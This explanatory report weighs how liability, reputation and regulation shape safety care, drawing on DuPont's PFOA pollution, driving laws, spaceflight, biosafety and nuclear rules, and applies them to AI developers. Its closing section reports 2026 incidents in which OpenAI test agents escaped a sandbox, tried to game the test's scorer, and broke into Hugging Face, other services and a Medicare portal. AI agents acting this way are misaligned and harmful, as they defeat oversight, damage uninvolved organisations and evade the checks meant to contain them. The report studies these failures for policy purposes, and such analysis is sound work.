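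A study of 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups found that the groups kept most of their highly polluting activities in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. One would expect this pattern if parent companies were trying to avoid liability, but it does not prove that motive, since a company might separate its factories from its offices for many other reasons.

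### Why polluting may have paid for DuPont

Small oil producers and weak subsidiaries took risks because they could not pay for the consequences. DuPont, the American chemical company, had the money to pay, but it still released PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, around its West Virginia plant from 1951 to 2013. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs DuPont's reasons from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

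In 1984 DuPont learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. It already knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. Executives met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or continue as before. They continued as before and then more than doubled production. The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates of what each choice would cost, in millions of 1984 dollars.

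| Choice in 1984 | Cost to DuPont | Harm to neighbours' health |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About 1,100 in lost profit | No new harm |
| Continue, with an incinerator | 18.8 | Much reduced |
| Continue as before | About 100, if caught | At least 369 |

The estimate of $369 million covers only six diseases among 70,000 people and leaves out all damage to the environment. Burning the waste was the best choice for society, but it was worthwhile for DuPont's shareholders only if the company thought its chance of having to pay was above about 19%.

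That figure is so high because much of the cost came decades later. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, penalties and medical monitoring, but more than half of it came due in 2017. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, the total was worth about $100 million when the executives met. If the $1.1 billion had been due immediately, a less than 2% chance of having to pay it would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

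Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance well below 19%. DuPont paid as much as it did only because four unlikely things happened. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it. DuPont's own lawyers wrote unguarded messages in the early days of email. West Virginia's highest court had just started letting people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

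That calculation is rough, because DuPont might have had to pay in some other way. No document records what chance the executives had in mind, or shows that they consciously decided to harm anyone. DuPont is also a single case, although Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because a large, respected company with a reputation for planning ahead seemed unlikely to behave this way.

DuPont did more to protect its workers from PFOA than to protect its neighbours. In 1981, after two of seven monitored babies born to women in the PFOA unit had birth defects, the company moved women out of the unit. It also set strict limits on workers' exposure, and executives at the 1984 meeting heard assurances that actual exposure was below those limits. The memo of that meeting contains no limit for the neighbours and no assurance that their water was safe, and DuPont did not warn them. A company can evidently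 take care to protect its own workers from a harm while neglecting the same harm to people outside the company.

The documents also support Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study PFOA's effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

### Drivers who could be hurt themselves

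Drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's, so they are a harder test of whether liability matters than oil producers and chemical companies, which mostly put other people's health at risk. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. During this period, many states made car insurance compulsory, and many adopted "no-fault" laws, which limit injured people's right to sue and make a driver's own insurer pay for injuries regardless of who caused the crash.

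Cohen and Dehejia estimate that the reduced liability under no-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the study, puts the increase at about 10%. Greater insurance coverage also increased deaths. Drivers who expect to pay less after a crash may go a little faster, drive more often, or be more willing to drive after drinking. The abstract of *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, reports that deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum coverage that drivers must buy.

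States with a growing accident problem might be more likely to adopt such laws, which could bias estimates of the laws' effects. Cohen and Dehejia used a statistical method meant to remove this bias, but it is less convincing than the fixed renewal dates in Texas. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) provides weaker evidence in the other direction, from states that began to license immigrants without legal status. Insurance coverage rose by about 1% and claims also increased, but road deaths did not measurably change. Such a small rise in coverage would probably not visibly affect deaths, and the policy also changed who could legally drive.

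If the larger estimates are right, drivers were more careful when they feared both injury and liability than when they feared injury alone. This is a problem for the strong form of the view that oversight should depend on who bears the loss, which assumes that people take enough care once their own interests are at stake. A driver's interest in staying alive covers only part of the loss, because a crash that could kill the driver could also kill somebody else.

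### Evidence that liability does little or does harm

Groups that escape liability do not always become careless. Akey and Appel mention several studies of companies in financial trouble that did not find the expected increase in risk-taking. American military hospitals provide a more direct test, because active-duty soldiers could not sue over careless treatment there, while family members treated there could. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019) found suggestive evidence that the hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of lawsuits seems to have led hospitals to provide some tests and treatments that patients did not need.

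Doctors differ from chemical companies in ways that may explain this. They meet the person they might harm, their colleagues can see their mistakes, and insurance usually pays their damages anyway. Engineers at an AI company rarely meet the outsiders their model might harm, so professional conscience is less likely to make them careful.

Liability can also hold back useful inventions. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with faulty medical implants began suing the companies that supplied the plastics. *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that this greater risk for suppliers led to a large fall in new implant patents compared with patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. A frontier AI developer resembles the plastics suppliers because thousands of other companies build products on its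 general-purpose model. Strict liability for the developer could therefore discourage its customers' inventions.

Liability can also encourage innovation. In an earlier article, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found fewer new medical device patents after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who have less to fear from lawsuits may be less interested in buying safer equipment. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, but the two results suggest that liability discourages some kinds of innovation and creates a market for others.

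### What reputation and regulation add

A company that does not fear a lawsuit may still fear damage to its reputation, but whether this protects anyone depends on whom the company has harmed. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much in share value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little loss to attribute to reputation. By contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputation as from legal penalties.

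Reputation adds the most deterrence when the people a company injures already deal with it. Investors who have lost money to a dishonest company can refuse to fund it again, but a family that has drunk polluted water may have no dealings with the polluter to end. The people who can punish a company this way are often those who could have protected themselves by contract.

Even customers and investors who care about strangers can act only on what they know. Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation can punish a company only if somebody discovers the harm, spreads the news and is believed, and if customers, staff or investors are then willing to leave. DuPont was the largest employer in the area and a major advertiser, and local journalists showed no interest when victims approached them. Other churchgoers shunned the farming family that first sued. National newspapers took up the story mainly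 after lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. By then the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or went unnamed in the coverage. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation works well against immediate, concentrated and certain harm but badly against harm that is delayed, spread out and uncertain.

Regulation could have filled the gap, but the main American law on toxic substances presumed that chemicals already in use in 1976, including PFOA, were safe. Regulators relied on companies to report evidence of substantial risk, and in 1991 they offered reduced penalties to those that admitted earlier failures to report. Companies sent in about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. They had withheld much of what they knew, and they disclosed it in response to a regulator's offer rather than a lawsuit.

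The Texas bond was also a regulation. Producers were already legally responsible for their wells, but many could escape that responsibility through bankruptcy until the state required a bond to renew their licences. Much of the apparent effect of liability in these studies comes from a rule that made liability hard to avoid.

### What AI developers say about their internal rules

No comparable study exists for AI developers. The most useful evidence is what they say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades their safety practices twice a year and sends them a survey. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. No company scored higher than a C+.

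OpenAI said in the survey that outside safety tests finished after "broad internal deployment", the point at which many teams in the company could use the model for normal work. It gave the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, in winter 2025. In that survey, one other company said that its outside tests came first, and another said that it had completed only certain tests before that point, including those for hacking ability and for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The 2026 index concludes that the risks of internal use remain under-examined, and urges OpenAI to evaluate them before broad internal use.

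Companies also differ in how strict their internal rules are. In the 2025 survey, one company had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. In 2026 one company said its formal rules for internal use were less strict than those for release. OpenAI said strong hacking ability made internal use a risk in itself, because a model that tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research might succeed. OpenAI also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions, and said it was speeding up work on further safeguards.

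Only five of the nine companies completed the 2026 survey, and the Future of Life Institute cannot check their answers. Companies that answer openly may look worse than those that stay silent. The question about timing covers only outside testers, so a company that answered "after" might have tested the model thoroughly itself before its staff began using it.

### Two explanations for looser internal rules

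Some developers may have looser rules for internal use because they expect to bear the loss from any failure themselves. Others may not have thought about outsiders. The worked example in the first section shows why it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose a developer runs its model on a sealed system, where a failure would cost the developer $20 million and harm nobody else. Basic care is best for both the developer and society, and insisting on full care would waste money. Now suppose the system is connected to the internet, and a failure could also cost outsiders $100 million. Full care is best for society, and a developer that expected to compensate the outsiders would choose it, but one that had overlooked them would still choose basic care. Someone who knew only that a developer took basic care could not tell whether it had chosen sensibly for a sealed system or badly for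 a connected one.

A developer that relaxes its rules only where it alone would bear the loss should tighten them when a model gains internet access, valuable passwords or the ability to break into networks, because the loss may then fall on others. It would help to know whether developers do this, but the survey distinguishes internal uses by how many teams have access, not by what the model can reach. OpenAI's answer suggests that it gives internal use more attention as hacking ability increases. Of the two dangers it mentions, sabotaged research is mainly OpenAI's own loss, while a model that copied itself out of the company could harm anyone. OpenAI did not say whose loss it had in mind.

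There are also more ordinary explanations. A company knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, so it has less reason to fear deliberate misuse by them than by the public. It may also want staff to find a model's faults before outsiders see it. Competition could also discourage any check that causes delay, whoever would bear the loss. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

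DuPont's case suggests that a company may also know about the risk to outsiders but give it too little weight. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont tested its neighbours' tap water and later set a limit of 1 part per billion for their exposure. When it found higher levels near the plant, it kept using PFOA, told no one outside the company, and raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. An AI company could likewise loosen an internal rule that protects outsiders once the rule became inconvenient, and nobody outside the company might know.

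### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

What matters most is a company's wealth compared with the harm it could do. In Texas, the bond requirement had no visible effect on closures among the largest fifth of producers, where the cutoff was only about $1 million in annual revenue. Frontier developers are far richer and can pay in full for ordinary accidents, such as deleted records or a damaged website, so the Texas study gives little reason to expect the possibility of bankruptcy to make them careless about such accidents. But a developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe is in much the same position as a small driller with a leaking well, because neither could pay for all the harm.

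DuPont is the better comparison for harm that a developer could afford to pay for. It was rich, and it knew much more about its chemical than regulators, journalists or victims did. AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders, especially when they use models internally, where no customers can notice a fault. But some AI failures are far easier to discover than a chemical in tap water. If a model breaks into another company's network, the victim may find out within days, so the developer could not count on a 33-year delay to make the damages cheap. Harm that victims cannot trace, such as a scam in which they never suspect AI, is closer to DuPont's case.

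The 5–9% rise in factory pollution is not a useful forecast for AI. Reducing ground pollution often has a fixed cost that does not affect how much a factory produces, whereas safety testing can delay a model's release or slow research, so a developer may have more to gain by skipping it. But factory owners risked little damage to their reputations by releasing a few more pounds of waste, while newspapers closely follow the few companies at the frontier of AI.

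There may also never be an AI study as good as these. Boomhower had records of more than 8,000 oil producers, which drilled similar wells and had accidents often enough to measure. The Future of Life Institute has nine companies to compare, each with different models and rules, and no statistical method can measure how a change in the law affects a catastrophe that has not happened. The Texas insurers could set prices using producers' safety records and finances, but anyone judging how careful an AI developer is would have to look inside the company.

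## Do other fields go easier on risks people take for themselves?

Some fields go easier on people who risk only themselves, but they usually protect outsiders first. The clearest case is American spaceflight, where a paying passenger may board a rocket that no official has certified as safe for people, but officials will not allow the launch if it exposes bystanders to more than a very small risk. Regulators give less weight to personal choice in laboratories and nuclear plants, where an accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

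### Spaceflight: a ceiling for bystanders and a signature for passengers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States. Its limits on risk to the public appear in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of the federal regulations. For each launch, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public on the ground may be no more than 0.0001, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. No individual bystander may face a risk above one in a million.

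A low average can still include a rare disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a crowd and injuring 100 people also gives an average of 1 in 10,000. The FAA therefore requires separate protection against accidents with many victims. The operator can meet this requirement by being ready to destroy a rocket that goes off course, showing that any foreseeable failure would cause very few casualties on average, or using a rocket that has proved reliable enough.

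There is no such ceiling for people on board. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing most kinds of passenger-safety rules, so that a young industry could gain experience first. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly. The statute, GovInfo's *License applications and requirements*, currently sets the end date at January 1, 2028. Until then the FAA can restrict a design or practice only if it has killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial flight, or come close to doing so. The bar does not limit the FAA's power to protect the public.

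The FAA has been slow to use even this exception. When Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight in 2014, killing one crew member, the agency issued no new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The accident investigators had not recommended any. By May 2025 the crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, and no passenger had died.

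NASA does not rely on this arrangement when it buys seats for its own astronauts. It requires the spacecraft's design to have an estimated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270.

| Person exposed | Highest risk allowed to that person |
|---|---|
| Member of the public on the ground | 1 in 1,000,000 per launch |
| Worker at a neighbouring launch operation | 1 in 100,000 per launch |
| NASA astronaut | 1 in 270 per mission, set by NASA as the customer |
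| Paying passenger | No limit |

NASA has engineers who can examine a spacecraft and enough money to make a company change it. A tourist has neither, so the FAA requires the company to explain the risk. Under eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements*, the company must describe in writing every known hazard that could cause serious injury, warn that there are also unknown hazards, and give the safety record of its vehicle and others that have carried people. It must also state that the government has not certified the vehicle. The passenger can ask questions before signing a consent form that names the vehicle.

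The law firm Procido objects in *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind* that companies only have to describe hazards in general terms, and that passengers may learn too little about illnesses that appear months or years later. Better forms could fix some of this, but not the deeper problem that the company may not have found the danger itself.

The FAA does regulate the crew. Pilots need training and medical certificates, even if they are willing to risk their own lives, because a pilot who passes out could crash into a town and hurt other people.

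### Who pays if the rocket hits someone

The operator also has to insure outsiders against injury and property damage. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the FAA estimates the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. It requires enough insurance to cover that loss, up to $500 million or the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

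Suppose a launch has a one in 5 million chance of causing $300 million of damage and a one in 50 million chance of causing $2 billion. The operator would need only $300 million of insurance, because the larger accident is too unlikely to count toward the requirement. Under a separate provision published by GovInfo, the government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that limit is high enough to cover the remaining $1.7 billion.

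The insurer must pay even if the operator has gone bankrupt or broken the terms of the policy. This solves the judgment-proof problem for ordinary accidents, since an injured stranger does not depend on the operator's wealth or honesty. Passengers do not count as third parties. They and the operator sign waivers of claims against each other.

These protections apply to one launch at a time, so they do little to limit the number of launches. Shavell found the same weakness in negligence law. Elon Musk hopes to launch SpaceX's Starship as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. If every launch were exactly at the FAA's limit, one bystander a year would be killed or seriously injured on average.

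Until June 2026 the FAA capped one yearly total, allowing at most 6,412 aircraft a year to cross the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. It chose that number to give 95% confidence that no fatal accident would happen in 80 years. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the agency dropped the cap in a June 8 memo, although aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous parts. The people in those aircraft never agreed to take on risk from a rocket launch. In November the FAA also proposed easier ways for operators to show that they have guarded against accidents with many victims, and the proposals are open for comment until December 9 (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). A regulator can thus keep a strict limit on the risk from each launch while the total risk to outsiders grows.

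### Laboratories: containment matters more than consent

A laboratory can endanger a city even if it sells nothing. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox caused by a strain researchers kept in the same building. Investigators never settled how the virus reached her. She infected her mother, who survived.

A scientist who is willing to catch a disease cannot accept that risk on behalf of the people he might infect, so biologists sort experiments by containment, the barriers between an organism and the outside world. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, ranging from level 1, an ordinary bench for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to level 4, a sealed facility for pathogens such as Ebola.

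The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has issued guidelines on genetically modified material since the 1970s. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that receives NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its projects of this kind, even those NIH doesn't fund. A private company that takes no NIH money can ignore them.

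Each institution has its own biosafety committee. The most sensitive experiments need approval from both the committee and NIH before they start, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). The committee also needs NIH's permission to let a project move to a lower level of containment. NIH thus decides directly on the cases where a mistake would matter most and leaves the rest to people on site.

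In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens. The policy described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require every committee to have at least five members, two of whom would represent the surrounding community and have no other connection to the institution. Members could not vote on projects they were involved in.

The draft also sorts accidents partly by who might be harmed. If a mouse at level 2 bites a researcher who needs only first aid, the institution would handle it. The institution would have to tell NIH about any possible exposure at level 3 or 4, and any release that might endanger the community (NIH, 2026). It would also have to publish reports on both kinds of accident, so outsiders could check whether it was classing serious accidents as minor.

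Some experiments with harmless organisms currently need approval from the full committee. NIH would let a single committee member approve them. It would relax its control because of what the organism can do, whether or not the owner promised to bear any loss.

The European Union used to sort work with genetically modified micro-organisms by purpose. Its 1990 directive on their contained use put small-scale teaching and research in a separate category from industrial work. But a dangerous virus is equally dangerous in a university and a factory, and in 1998 the EU replaced those categories with four classes of risk. The current directive, from 2009, still uses those classes.

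| Class of work | Risk | What the laboratory needs before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | One notification when it first uses the premises |
| 2 | Low | A notification of the work, and a wait of up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Written consent from the authority |
| 4 | High | Written consent from the authority |

The laboratory assesses the risk itself and must keep a record of its reasoning. If it is unsure which of two classes applies, it must use the stricter protective measures unless it convinces the authority that weaker ones are enough. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside the laboratory, an emergency plan must be in place before work begins. The directive also requires national authorities to carry out inspections.

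### The reservoir that flooded a mine

Courts faced a similar problem long before genetic engineering. In the 1860s John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in England. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself.

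In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made Rylands pay anyway. It approved a rule Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in a lower court two years earlier, that someone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural".

Rylands used the reservoir only for his own business. Under the strong form of matching oversight to who bears the cost, this might have looked like a private risk until the shafts gave way. Blackburn's rule let him take the risk without asking permission but made him bear the loss if the water escaped. However, it gave nobody the power to inspect the site, and it helped Fletcher only because Rylands could afford to pay.

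English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an explosion in a munitions factory injured a government inspector working there. She lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. A person who goes inside therefore has to prove negligence, while a neighbour may not have to.

In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's solvent seeped through its floor and polluted a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The tannery won because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. This foreseeability requirement could matter a great deal for a new technology, since developers might not be liable for the dangers they understood least.

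In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a leak from a water pipe serving a block of flats washed away the ground under a gas main. The House of Lords refused to apply the rule to an ordinary water supply. It confined liability to dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to damage to land or to rights over it. The rule therefore does not cover personal injury, and probably does not cover a stranger's deleted data. Australia's highest court had gone further in 1994 and absorbed the whole rule into negligence.

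### How the American test compares

American judges developed the reservoir rule into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the category that Weil wants to apply to frontier AI. The second edition of the Restatement, published in the 1970s, lists six factors for a court to weigh together. The table compares these factors with English law after *Transco*.

| American factor | Nearest English equivalent |
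|---|---|
| A high degree of risk to other people or their property | An exceptionally high danger if the thing escapes |
| Harm that is likely to be great | Considered as part of the same danger |
| A risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate | None; the owner pays even if care would have prevented the escape |
| An activity that is not in common usage | An extraordinary and unusual use of land |
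| An activity that does not suit the place | Whether the use is unusual for that time and place |
| Dangers that outweigh the activity's value to the community | Little weight; providing jobs does not make a use "natural" |

The American test does not require anything to escape from the defendant's land, and it covers personal injury. But it is harder to satisfy in another way, because courts also consider whether reasonable care could have eliminated the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. On the same reasoning, a developer whose model escaped because of a basic security lapse would be a weaker candidate for strict liability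 than one whose model escaped despite every known precaution.

Research can be subject to strict liability even when the researcher stays on his own property. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), neighbours blamed vibrations from a rocket motor test for damage to their well. A California appeals court treated the test as dangerous enough for strict liability.

The latest Restatement of Torts makes an exception to strict liability for people who approach a dangerous activity to get some benefit from it. If a tiger attacked a tourist who was visiting it for fun, the tourist would usually have to prove negligence, while a neighbour attacked in his garden would not. American courts thus distinguish volunteers from strangers roughly as the FAA does, but only after somebody is hurt.

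### Nuclear power: a cap, a pool and an inspector

In the 1950s American electricity companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident might ruin them and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry.

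The insurance now has two layers. In 2024 each plant had to carry $500 million in insurance. If an accident cost more, the owners of all the large reactors would share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, which made about $16 billion available in total. For a $5 billion accident, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners of roughly 95 reactors would pay about $47 million per reactor. In a serious accident the owners also give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. If this money runs out, the companies owe nothing more and victims depend on Congress for any further compensation.

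This resembles Friedman's proposal for frontier developers but rewards care less, because careless and careful owners pay the same amount per reactor into the shared layer.

A nuclear reactor's owner still has a strong reason to avoid an accident, because a meltdown destroys the reactor. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the cleanup cost about $1 billion, while insurers paid about $71 million for outsiders' claims and related legal costs. By that measure, the owner's loss was about 14 times everyone else's.

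The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had recently begun to station its own inspectors at some plants. After the accident it extended this to every site, even though those figures alone might have suggested that the company could supervise itself. The inspectors work at the plant full time, can see its records and equipment, and move on every few years so that they do not become too close to its staff.

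The decision makes sense because the next accident might have been much worse for outsiders. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or roughly 12 times the American pool. The same failures of training and equipment can cause an accident that stays inside the plant or one that forces a region to evacuate, and nobody can tell beforehand which.

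Kierans and colleagues think that capping liability could persuade AI developers to accept certification and document their safety work. The liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act is weak evidence for such a voluntary bargain, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence, and licensed owners must accept inspections whether or not they value the cap. A cap by itself would only reduce an AI developer's liability. It does more good if outsiders already have the power to inspect the developer.

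### Three conditions for lighter scrutiny

Regulators in these fields are more lenient when the people who might be hurt have really consented, when containment reliably protects those who have not, and when somebody other than the operator can check both. A passenger's consent can justify the risk to that passenger, but only containment can protect people on the ground. Neither safeguard is worth much if the company alone decides whether it has been achieved.

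Consent has to come from the person at risk, who needs to understand the danger and be free to refuse. A space tourist meets this test better than most people, since nobody needs a trip to space. An employee is a harder case because he may lose his job if he refuses. In a company that uses AI, shareholders might reasonably accept the risk of losing the company's own data, but they cannot consent for customers whose medical records are stored on the same machine.

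Containment has to hold when something goes wrong, and the owner's confidence is poor evidence that it will. Rylands thought he had an ordinary reservoir. Under the biological rules, a laboratory must assess what the organism could do outside and what physically stops it from escaping, and must use stronger protection when it is unsure. The FAA similarly judges a launch by where the pieces would fall if the rocket failed. In both cases the operator has to provide the evidence before starting.

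An outside check can also fail. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though there were plenty of inspections and procedures were formally correct. A biosafety committee where most members work for the institution could have the same problem, although two outside members and published minutes would make it harder to hide. The check for space passengers is weaker still, since the FAA can confirm that a company has given the required warnings without judging whether the vehicle is safe enough to board.

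The European rules suggest that checking these conditions can take little work. That matters because the strong form was meant to save inspectors for cases where outsiders are at risk, and a defender might object that checking defeats this purpose. Under the European rules, a laboratory that handles only harmless microbes notifies the authority once, keeps its risk assessments on file, and can then start new projects of the same kind without asking again. It has to go back to the authority when it wants to work with something more dangerous.

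## Who paid when models escaped from internal tests in 2026?

In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of several uninvolved organisations while developers and testers were measuring what the models could do. The developers paid for their own investigations, and the affected organisations paid for their own repairs. By early December, no victim had publicly reported receiving compensation. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In several other cases, the tester had left the models connected to the internet, on purpose or by accident, so they did not have to escape a closed test.

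### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers. The other was a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never meant to release. OpenAI explained in its August technical report that it had switched off some safeguards, including filters against hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. To protect everyone else, it relied on a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment without open access to the internet.

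Many separate copies of the models ran as agents, each working on a task over many steps. They got around the sandbox's controls, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face using login details that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

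OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, but it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week after the break-in.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
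| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

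Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew the source, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran its tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

### What the attack cost, and whom

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at a service that OpenAI has not named. By late July, OpenAI had counted four other services its agents had breached, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be more.

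| Who | What they lost or had to do | Cost made public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rebuilt servers, replaced passwords and hired forensic specialists; lost control of private code and data | None |
| Modal's customer | Had its application taken over and used in the attack | None |
| User of the unnamed service | Had an account used to store stolen passwords and attack tools | None; OpenAI found no wider damage to the service |
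| METR and Redwood Research | Investigated without pay | None for their time; OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits |
| OpenAI | Investigated, rebuilt systems, stopped work on the research model, delayed its Astra model and faced state investigations | An estimated $4–15 million, for computing alone |

Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI said it had used 3 million hours of chip time to search its records. Three experts valued that time at $4–15 million, with about $7 million as a safe guess. Some of that may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case the company would have given up research instead of spending extra money. One of its engineers did say that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a loss of trust could cost it far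 more than the computing.

OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which broke into the company's systems in a separate series of attacks and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research did not examine those attacks because OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7–13. Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026) point out in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* that the two organizations' remit also excluded the decisions by managers and staff that let the testing continue.

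Nobody can yet work out OpenAI's share of the total. If Hugging Face spent $1 million on repairs, OpenAI's computing bill alone would be about seven times as large. The case would then resemble Three Mile Island, where the owner lost far more than the neighbours, but the next accident could have been much worse for the neighbours. Forlini notes that a similar attack could hit a hospital or a bank.

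Safeguards on other companies' models added to Hugging Face's work. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese model on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

### Attacks that victims could not trace for months

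Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the Australian government learned of an earlier break-in only when OpenAI told it. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending figures broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, calculates that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 to tell the government. OpenAI sent the news to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

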